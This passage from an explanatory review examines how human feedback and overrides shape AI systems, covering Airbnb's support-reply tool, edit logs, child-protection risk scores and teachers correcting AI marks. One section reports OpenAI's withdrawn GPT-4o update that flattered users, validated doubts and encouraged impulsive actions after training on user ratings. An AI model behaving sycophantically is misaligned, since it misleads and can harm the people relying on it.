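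Peck, who wrote the *Da Silva Moore* opinion and now works at a law firm, calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) also points out that the plaintiffs never challenged that use, so Beeler did not have to decide a dispute about it. She treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review and applied the existing rules. She did not find that its results were accurate, set a minimum for recall, or say how many documents a person must check.

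The requirement to show a specific deficiency is hard for the requesting side to meet. An elusion test is one of the best ways to show that a review missed documents, but in *Schulte* the plaintiffs could not get its results until they had shown a deficiency some other way. They might do this with an email from another source that LinkedIn should have produced but did not. Without such evidence, the requesting side has to ask earlier. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* recommends that parties agree on validation terms in advance. They could, for example, require an expert to read a random sample of the entire collection blind, including documents that the search strings excluded, and to share the resulting recall estimate with both sides.

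## Customer support staff who correct suggested replies

Corrected replies to customers are harder for software to learn from than a lawyer's decision to mark a document as relevant, which is already a label. If a support employee discards a suggested reply and writes her own, her text doesn't show whether the system found the wrong policy, misread the right one, or just wrote in a tone she dislikes.

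*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb, the holiday rental company, that suggests replies for support staff and collects their feedback while they serve customers. "Agent" in the title means a member of the support staff. Airbnb had previously labelled old conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and each update of its models took three months.

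### What staff record

The system works in three steps. A retrieval model searches about ten thousand documents, such as help pages, internal policies and past cases, and picks 75 candidates. A ranking model scores these and passes on the best eight. A generation model, a large language model (LLM), then writes a reply from those eight documents and the conversation. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

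The employee sees two suggested replies in random order and records four things:

| What she records | Form | What it retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply she prefers | "Slightly better", "better" or "significantly better" | Generation |
| Whether she used it, and why | A decision and a comment in her own words | Generation |
| Whether the retrieved documents were relevant | A mark for each document | Retrieval and ranking |
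| What knowledge was missing | A document the system failed to find, or a practice nobody had written down | Mainly retrieval |

Each preference compares two replies, and training makes the generation model more likely to produce the preferred one. The retrieval and ranking models learn from documents that staff marked relevant or irrelevant. A document that the system retrieved but the employee rejected is especially useful, because the software had selected it as relevant.

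Keeping feedback on the search separate from feedback on the generation model means each correction can be used to fix the part that failed. If the search didn't retrieve the right policy, training the generation model on better replies won't fix the search, and may teach the model to state policies it was not given.

### One ticket, from suggestion to training example

In an invented support ticket, a guest asks for a refund because a storm has stopped the ferry to the island where he has booked a cottage. Reply A offers him half, under the host's cancellation terms. Reply B refuses, citing a page about missed flights.

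The employee marks reply A as "better" but uses neither suggestion. That morning the company announced full refunds for everyone booked on the island, and she gives this as her reason. She marks the cancellation terms as relevant and the page about missed flights as irrelevant, and adds the announcement as missing knowledge. She writes to the guest that he will get all his money back.

The retrieval and ranking models can now learn to connect the guest's message with the announcement rather than with missed flights. The generation model could learn that reply A is better than reply B, but a preference between the two does not record that A is also wrong.

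Zhao and colleagues found a partial remedy. Training the generation model on clear preferences alone raised its helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766. But its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109, meaning less overlap between the documents the model cites and those a person cites. They then kept only the pairs in which the employee had used the reply she preferred. Helpfulness was then 0.718 and citation 0.137, both above their starting scores. This rule excludes the ferry ticket from the generation model's training pairs, so the model does not learn to offer half.

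### Screening the feedback

Staff make mistakes when they fill in these forms during a conversation. A human expert and an LLM verifier, a language model with instructions for checking, therefore compare the feedback with what the employee actually did. They look for four kinds of conflict:

- She prefers one reply but selects the other.
- She rejects a reply for its formatting, then uses the same formatting herself.
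- She follows a policy but marks it irrelevant.
- She tells the customer something important, such as a refund amount, without recording where it came from.

If the employee in the ferry ticket had promised a full refund but forgotten to add the announcement, the verifier should flag the omission. But the verifier only finds inconsistencies, so if she had misread the announcement and recorded her misreading faithfully, her feedback would pass.

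Airbnb then filters the data with rules and another LLM check. In one test, the LLM check removed 14.3% of the retrieval and ranking examples and 34.5% of the generation examples. Zhao and colleagues trained the models with and without this step. With it, the retrieval model found 70.8% of the relevant documents instead of 67.0%, and the citation score rose from 0.112 to 0.131. The other measures did not change significantly.

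Without the filter, models trained on feedback collected during work had the same retrieval, ranking and citation scores, to three decimal places, as models trained on Airbnb's old offline labels. On these measures, the advantage of the feedback seems to depend on the filter.

The LLM verifier's reliability remains uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between its scores and those of human reviewers, and they average the two to save money. But for this comparison they publish only eight pairs of averages, one for each kind of feedback collected either during or after the conversation. The correlation shows that the verifier and the reviewers found the same kinds of feedback unreliable, but they may have flagged different tickets. For missing knowledge recorded after the conversation, the verifier put accuracy at 57.6% and the human reviewers at 70.3%.

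*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from another Airbnb team, tested an LLM judge more directly. GPT-4o and human annotators assessed AI-written case notes from 522 cases, and the team compared both with an expert auditor's assessments. On whether the notes captured promises made to the customer, GPT-4o had 96.5% accuracy, but only 39% precision and 58% recall. The human annotators had the same accuracy, with precision and recall both at 33%. GPT-4o was also about 15 times faster. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for ordinary annotators on this task, but a poor one for the auditor.

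### What the pilot measured

Forty support staff took part in the Agent-in-the-Loop pilot and gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases. They served customers in the United States by message and had hours rather than seconds to reply. The table compares Airbnb's earlier system with versions retrained on offline labels and on the new feedback.

| Measure | Earlier system | Offline labels | Feedback during work |
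|---|---|---|---|
| Recall among the 75 retrieved documents | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Precision among the 8 ranked documents | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the new system improved on the earlier one by 11.7% in recall, 14.8% in precision and 8.4% in helpfulness. Retraining on offline labels alone achieved about half of the gain in recall and 70% of the gain in precision. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new system's reply 60% of the time and the old one's 33%. The rate at which staff used suggested replies rose by 4.5%. Retraining now takes weeks instead of three months, which matters when policies change quickly.

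The comparison somewhat favours the new feedback because the test cases came from the same collection of staff feedback as the training data. The helpfulness score is also partly automated. It combines a model trained on human preferences with several GPT-4 checks, and the model and the checks each agree with experts about 80% of the time.

Stronger models gained less. With the same feedback, the helpfulness score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.373 to 0.636, while that of a 70-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.632 to 0.644. Companies that already use more capable models may gain little in writing quality. They would still need someone to report missing knowledge, since no model can draw on that morning's announcement unless the search finds it.

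Giving feedback also takes time. The median was between one and two minutes for each of the four steps, but some entries took far longer. After removing the most extreme times, Zhao and colleagues report averages that add up to about 10 minutes for a case with all four steps. Each employee annotated about 11 cases a day, which would make nearly two hours of feedback, though some of that time may have been spent on other things. Zhao and colleagues write that these employees remained about as productive as those who gave none, but they publish no figures for this.

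A further experiment with about 2,000 cases tested whether staff could give the feedback after the conversation. The delay made almost no difference for three of the four steps, but agreement with the reviewers on missing knowledge fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge at once and leaving the rest until the customer has an answer.

The researchers left measuring customer satisfaction, resolution time and the amount of editing to future work. The pilot was short and only in English, and they warn that staff might tire of annotating. The pilot gives good evidence that the system found better documents and wrote replies that staff preferred, but no evidence that more customers had their problems solved.

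### When an edit changes the decision

Many companies will not ask staff four questions about every reply, but they can still log how staff edit the AI's text without giving them extra work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such a log. Developers can use the edited text as the answer to imitate, treat it as preferable to the original, or train the model to reduce the amount of editing. In tests with simulated users, combining methods worked better than using any one alone.

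The third method assumes that more editing means a worse answer. If the employee handling the ferry ticket had edited reply A instead of starting again, she could have corrected the decision by changing one word, "half", to "all". If reply A had already offered a full refund, she might have rewritten forty words of stiff apology without changing the decision. The usual measure counts the characters or word fragments that changed, so it would rate the wrong refund as a much smaller fault than the stiff apology.

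Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied university security analysts who investigate alerts with an AI system that gathers evidence and drafts a report. In 34 of 108 cases, the analysts deleted the AI's recommended action and filed a report that recommended none. The median similarity between draft and final report was 94.2% in these cases and 97.2% where the analysts kept the recommendation. Someone who looked only at similarity would hardly notice that the analysts had changed the decision in almost a third of the cases.

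Nor were all these changes corrections of an AI error. In two cases the analysts deleted the action because it had already happened. The AI also marked 15 alerts as uncertain because they showed a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts closed them as harmless, since they knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels. (The analysts had seen the AI's reasoning and chose which alerts to give it, so the study cannot show how often either was right.)

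Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard record for such changes. CHAP is a draft format for logging work that people and AI agents do together, and its authors work at the company Brightbeam AI. If the employee had edited reply A, the record might hold the following:

| Part of the record | Ferry ticket |
|---|---|
| Original | Reply A, offering half |
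| Change | "half" becomes "all" |
| Result | The reply as sent |
| Reviewer and time | The employee, 10:42 |
| Reason | Full refunds for this island since this morning |
| Tags | Temporary policy, refund amount |
| Policy | The storm announcement |
| Intent preserved | No |

The last line separates a refining edit, which expresses the same decision better, from a replacing edit, which substitutes a different one. Shahid and colleagues argue that the two need different fixes. Frequent refining edits suggest that the AI reaches the right decision but presents it badly, so a developer might change the prompt or a template. Frequent replacing edits suggest that it reaches the wrong decision, perhaps because a policy is ambiguous or the system lacks information.

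A count that combines refining and replacing edits can fall while the number of wrong decisions rises. Suppose that staff make 90 refining and 10 replacing edits one month, then 60 refining and 30 replacing edits the next. The total falls from 100 to 90, but the number of wrong decisions triples.

Training on all the edits together has a similar problem. If most of them concern tone, the model will mostly learn tone. The few replacing edits can also mislead the model if the log leaves out the reason for the change. If the log shows only that "half" became "all", the model may learn to offer full refunds whenever a ferry stops, long after the storm announcement has expired.

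The yes-or-no field for whether an edit preserves a reply's intent is useful but too coarse. In one example from the CHAP paper, a reviewer makes a reply to a customer warmer and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. The record marks the intent as preserved, although requesting the credit looks like a new decision. Two reviewers could easily fill in this field differently, so a company should measure their agreement before it relies on the answers. CHAP has not yet been evaluated empirically, and the paper cautions against treating overrides as automatic ground truth, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

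At Airbnb, Wu and colleagues log each case note before and after an edit, but they use the pair for training only if an LLM and human reviewers find a clear improvement. Retraining on about 8,000 examples raised the overall quality score from 0.879 to 0.885, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Cheap ratings from customers

Customers can give feedback too, and collecting a thumbs-up or a score out of five costs the company almost nothing. It can collect millions of ratings while forty employees annotate 5,000 cases. Customers also know whether the reply solved their problem, which the employee often never learns.

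A customer's rating mixes what the customer knows with how he feels about the answer. A guest will probably give five stars if he receives a refund he was not entitled to, and may give one if the company correctly refuses his claim. He may not know the company's policy, but the employee usually does, and she has to send the reply in the company's name.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba received an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Staff could use, change or ignore its suggestions. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Customers had a better experience, but staff were no better at solving their problems,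 so ratings alone would have overstated the improvement.

The averages also hid the fact that the assistant lowered customer ratings and increased repeat contacts for the fifth of employees with the highest previous ratings. These employees used its suggestions less than others did, so Ni and colleagues doubt that they relied on it too much. The researchers think it disrupted how these employees handled several chats at once, since the employees spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly. A company that wants feedback from its best staff should therefore check whether the tool or its feedback form is slowing them down.

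### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI gave customer ratings a larger role in training and released an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy.

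In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

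The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test of the update without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

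Before release, OpenAI's own experts spent time talking to the model. These were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for how its models should behave. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly reported it in these tests. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, though none of them specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's experts were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

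The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. If the model had learned to please users, that flaw would have improved its results in the trial. The experts' impression was vague, but it was a different kind of evidence.

Still, the decision was harder at the time than it looks now. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very difficult to find what is wrong with one. OpenAI has not published how often its experts felt uneasy about a model that later turned out to be fine, so nobody can say how many good updates it would have held back by always following their instincts. The testers' comment also had the same weakness as an override without a reason. If they had collected the answers that bothered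 them, their colleagues could have looked for a pattern and built a test for it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its user trials. It planned to let some volunteers try new models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The most important change for its expert testers was that OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as grounds for stopping a release. It said it would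 do so on human judgement alone if necessary, even when user trials looked good.

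## Child protection workers who can override a risk score

OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than its testers' vague unease. Workers on a child protection hotline can face the same conflict on a single call, when what they hear about a family doesn't match the risk score. Wrongly dismissing a call may leave a child in danger, and an unnecessary investigation puts a family through an intrusive visit.

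Much of the research on this conflict comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its Department of Human Services has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016.

### From a call to a decision

By law, the county must investigate every call that alleges physical or sexual abuse, so the tool covers only the other calls (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). These concern neglect and other worries about a child's wellbeing, and the county can choose to investigate or dismiss them. Workers call investigating a call "screening in" and dismissing it "screening out".

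*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version of the tool worked. A worker could look up hundreds of facts about the people named in a call, including earlier contact with child protection, criminal history and use of public services. Few workers could use so many facts systematically on every call, so the tool condensed them into one number. For each child, one model estimated the chance that the county would place the child outside the home, and another estimated the chance of another call about the child. Both were trained on calls from April 2010 to July 2014. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, where 20 marks the riskiest 5%. The worker saw only the highest score across both models and all the children on the call.

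These inputs describe a family's past, but the worker also hears what the caller says is happening now, and may see that an investigator visited the family a month ago. A complaint about a family with a long history can be trivial, and a family with no history can be in serious trouble, so the county did not expect workers to follow the score on every call.

Workers had less freedom when scores were high. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", though the worker could still dismiss it with a supervisor's approval. This restriction was milder than the penalties some health insurance staff describe for departing from an algorithm.

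The county was still using the tool in May 2024. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described it then as estimating one outcome, the chance that a judge would order a child removed from home within two years. The department's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also describes the tool as in use. The best evidence on overrides comes from the tool's first 17 months.

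### When the software displayed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that when the software queried its database during a call, it sometimes received a zero instead of the real value. A parent with several earlier referrals might therefore appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to test whether workers followed incorrect scores.

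The researchers compared decisions from the 19 months before the launch with those from the 17 months after it. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls.

Workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, probably because it had a fixed number of investigators, but after the launch workers chose more of the calls with high scores. The table gives the rates for calls in the "mandatory" range.

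| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Before the launch, correct score in the mandatory range | 58% |
| After the launch, correct score in the mandatory range | 71% |
| After the launch, "mandatory" label on the screen | 66% |
| After the launch, "mandatory" label on the screen by mistake | 57% |

Workers dismissed a third of the calls with the label, and 43% of those given it by mistake. The 66% in the table includes the mistaken labels, so the difference between correct and mistaken labels is larger than the nine points shown. Every dismissal in the last two rows also needed a supervisor's approval, so supervisors may deserve part of the credit.

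The pattern was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations seem to support these choices. Among the families it investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. For scores that were too high, workers made a similar correction only at the very top of the scale.

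De-Arteaga and colleagues found neither severe automation bias nor its opposite, algorithm aversion, among these workers. Severe automation bias would have led them to treat all calls with the same displayed score alike. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a system can reduce the damage from its errors.

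### Why the workers could see past the fault

The type of error probably helped. The fault replaced parts of a family's history with zeros, but workers could still open the correct history in the county's data system. Like the invoice clerk who knows about the broken olive oil, they had access to evidence that the tool lacked, though theirs was on another screen.

A mistake in the model itself would be harder to catch. If the model gave too much weight to a parent's use of public services, every input would still be correct, and workers would have no better score on another screen to compare it with. The Allegheny fault shows how workers responded to missing data, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would notice a badly designed model.

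De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two more features of the workplace. The workers had screened calls for years without a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. It is unclear whether people hired after the launch would do as well, and Bainbridge raised the same question about the second generation of plant operators. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, for example by listing "earlier referrals: 0" beside a family the worker knew well. It might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

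In this data, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the software should have displayed. The correct score is still only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it may have been right.

The workers may also not have noticed any errors. Two families could have the same displayed score of 12 but very different records if the fault had left part of one family's history out of the score. A worker who read the records and never looked at the score would investigate the family with the worse history more often, and would appear to be correcting the tool. This could explain why, among calls whose correct score was in the mandatory range, workers investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

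That result also makes the rise from 58% to 71% harder to explain. If the label and the high scores caused it, the rise should be concentrated in calls where workers saw them. Badly underestimated calls were rare, so chance may hide a difference. Or the tool's arrival may have made workers pay more attention to family history on every call.

Another problem is that the researchers recalculated the scores from later records, and details such as the suspected perpetrator can change as a case develops. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the recalculated score, the worker who ordered the investigation would seem to have spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros, which seems reasonable. Overall, the study is good evidence that these workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they recognised when it was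 wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

Checking what happened to the children may not settle the matter, because the worker's decision determines which outcomes the county can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

| Question | If the county investigates | If the county dismisses the call |
|---|---|---|
| Would an investigation lead to the child's removal? | Known | Unknown |
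| Would someone report the family again if nobody investigated? | Unknown | Known |

Each call is either investigated or dismissed, so an override log can't show what would have happened under the other choice. This makes it poor training data. Suppose that 100 calls carry the "mandatory" label, that workers dismiss 34 of them, the same proportion as in Allegheny, and that the 66 investigations lead to 20 removals. The removal figures below are invented, for scenarios that differ only in how good the overrides were.

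| | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Removals after the 66 investigations | 20 | 20 |
| Removals that investigating the other 34 would have led to | 2 | 14 |
| True rate for all 100 calls | 22% | 34% |
| Rate if developers use only the investigated calls | 30% | 30% |
| Rate if developers count dismissed calls as "not removed" | 20% | 20% |

The county never sees the second row, so its records are identical in both cases. A developer who retrains the model on those records will get the same wrong answer whether the workers were excellent or careless. Even a complete record of removals would be an imperfect measure of harm to children, because officials and a judge decide whether to remove a child.

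In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020), Coston, Mishler and colleagues demonstrated the effect on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. They trained models to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months, which the county can observe whether or not it investigates. They trained the standard model on all the calls, so if an investigation had helped a family and no second call came, the model learned to rate similar families as low-risk. They trained the alternative model only on dismissed calls, so that it would estimate the risk of not investigating.

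The researchers then looked at children whom the county had later placed outside the home. If each model had selected half of the calls for investigation, the standard model would have included just over half of these children and the alternative model 73%. In predicting placement among investigated calls, the standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the alternative had 0.62.

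To score a model on the risk of doing nothing, Coston and colleagues needed an estimate of that risk for the investigated calls too. They used a method called doubly robust estimation, which gives each call the value

ŝ + (1 − T)/(1 − π) × (Y − ŝ)

Here ŝ is the predicted chance of another report without an investigation, and π is the estimated chance that workers would investigate a call like this one. T is 1 if they investigated and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if another report came and 0 if not. The second term is zero for an investigated call, which leaves only the prediction. For a dismissed call, it corrects the prediction by the error the county observed.

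Suppose ŝ is 0.3, workers investigate 75% of such calls, and they dismissed this one, but the family was reported again. The call's value is 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1. This is too high to be a probability for one family because the call also represents three similar calls that workers investigated. The average of these values over thousands of calls is a sensible estimate.

The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the outcome. Nobody can test this assumption, but Coston and colleagues consider it plausible because their data include the workers' own ratings of risk. It fits override logs poorly, though, because an override is most valuable when the worker knows something the records don't contain. If workers dismiss calls from people they recognise as malicious neighbours, the dismissed calls will be safer than they appear in the records.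 A model trained on them will underestimate the risk to families with similar records. Recording the reason for each override, as Shahid and colleagues propose, would add some of the workers' knowledge to the data.

Random assignment avoids the assumption. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, ran a field experiment at a car spare-parts retailer to study how the power to override a data-driven tool affects profit. An experiment in child protection carries more serious risks than stocking the wrong parts. A county can't leave children in danger at random, but it can randomise whether workers see a risk score.

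### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of risk scores in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores workers could see or a group whose scores were hidden. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

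In this county, teams made the decisions. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through the latest calls. Someone read the caller's account aloud, a colleague looked up the family's history, and a team member entered the call in the tool, which displayed either a score or nothing. The team then discussed the call until everyone agreed.

The score ran from 1 to 20, as in Allegheny, and estimated the chance that the county would remove the child within two years. That chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The current allegation was not an input. Nobody had to consult or follow the score, and there was no "mandatory" label. Teams wrote the score in their notes for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see.

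Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on whether the county investigated. They started counting visits 30 days after a child entered the trial, to leave out medical checks that an investigation might have prompted.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
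| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to substance exposure per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Combined index of six types of visit | 0 (average) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on that index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the fall in injuries is suggestive but not statistically significant. The change in the combined index is significant, and all six of its components moved in the same direction. However, Grimon and Mills registered only the components in advance, not the way they combined them or the analysis of the worst 1%. They detected no change in removals or repeat reports. The trial gives fairly good evidence that the score helped children, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

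The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and then $15,000 a year to maintain, which is cheap by the standards of public services. These figures exclude the salaries of the county's existing teams.

### A useful score that workers did not follow

With the score, the teams investigated about 30% of children, no more than before. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose different children within each range of scores. Among the children they dismissed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had seen the score, although this difference was only marginally significant. Among those they investigated, the share in whom the investigator discovered an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

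Grimon and Mills think the score changed what the teams paid attention to. The discussion notes partly support this. When teams had a score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". A high score may have prompted someone to ask what had changed since the last report. Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complex cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or a discussion of at least 15 minutes.

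The teams also had good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. Investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score in the previous year. The teams had to judge how much another visit would help, and the model estimated only how much danger a child was in.

This explanation is less certain than the hospital results because the notes vary in quality and the researchers chose which words to count. The score itself seems to have mattered, beyond any reminder to consider family history. Teams checked the tool for both groups, and when a temporary fault hid scores they should have seen, the children's outcomes resembled those of the control group. Grimon and Mills don't rule out a general reminder effect, though.

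### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by ranking the children in the control group by score and assuming that the top 30% would be investigated.

The researchers knew the outcome when the workers and the algorithm would have made the same choice. When the workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have dismissed, the researchers assumed that dismissal would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. When only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation. At realistic values for those benefits, workers with the score had better results than the algorithm, even with the assumption in its favour. The difference was not statistically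 significant, so the simulation gives no reason to remove the workers' discretion but does not prove that they do better than the algorithm.

A second comparison is relevant to Allegheny's "mandatory" label. Without the score, the Colorado teams dismissed some children who would have scored 20, and those children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. The difference was only 0.1 for children with a score of 20 who were dismissed when the teams could see it. A rule requiring an investigation at 20 might have helped teams without the score, but it would have added little for teams who had it. Allegheny's workers may differ, because the Colorado teams discussed cases as a group, in a county where history was only part of the discussion.

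### Did workers reduce racial disparities?

A model trained on past decisions can reproduce past bias. If the county used to investigate Black families more readily, those families have longer records, and longer records raise the score. Workers who override the score might correct this bias or add their own.

In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of Black children whom the county investigated fell slightly after the tool was launched, while the share of white children rose slightly. Among calls in the mandatory range, investigations increased for both groups, slightly more for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no visible difference. The researchers concluded that the tool did not significantly reduce or worsen the disparities they measured.

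Two other Allegheny studies, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), were more positive. Grimon and Mills report that both found smaller racial disparities in the county's interventions with the tool, though the effects on children's welfare were less clear. Both studies used designs similar to a before-and-after comparison, which measures the combined effect of the score and the workers. That kind of comparison can't establish how much disparity the scores would have produced if workers had simply followed them.

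The Colorado simulation addresses that question for a different county. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than workers without the score did. Workers who could see the score avoided most of that increase. For Black children, seeing the score seems to have reduced a disparity in the workers' decisions. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, while teams with it investigated both groups at about the same rate. But there were only 170 Black children in the trial, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true gap could be far from 60 points.

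The results on health disparities also call for caution, because Grimon and Mills now say that the reductions in harm gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested jointly, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a command in their statistics software.

### Harmful overrides and missing ones

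In Kentucky's bail system, overrides seem to have widened the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions after judges there began to receive risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, which also contributed to the wider gap.

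Bail judges in Kentucky and child protection workers in Colorado had the same power to override a risk score. But the Colorado workers had a fresh account of the family that the model lacked, and they had to justify their decision to four colleagues, whereas a bail judge usually decides alone. These differences might explain the contrasting results, but nobody has tested them against each other. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity on some measures when teams were larger, although the county did not assign team sizes at random.

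People can also fail to override a score when they should. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI system.

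The outcome was what they call the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's final mark and the fair one. (Despite its name, it does not compare groups of students.)

| Error in the original mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed an AI had given it. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under a colleague's mark; the unadjusted difference in the table is 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

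The larger problem is that teachers corrected too little in every condition in the table. The original mark was wrong by three points, and teachers left about half of the error in place when the mark was too harsh and about 60% when it was too lenient. They did this even though the correct answers were marked in front of them and, as far as the experiment's description shows, they had no other work waiting. The AI label made this reluctance to correct somewhat worse in one direction.

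Goulas and colleagues explain the effect by saying that teachers saw the harsh AI as competent and responsible. Their own data make this doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations. They also collected these ratings only after the teachers had given their marks. The effect of the label on harsh marks is much better supported than this explanation, because the evidence for it comes from random assignment.

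The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. A school might well choose such teachers to supervise an AI grader. It could first give them some marks known to be too harsh or too lenient, and measure how far they corrected each kind.

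## Radiologists who read mammograms with AI

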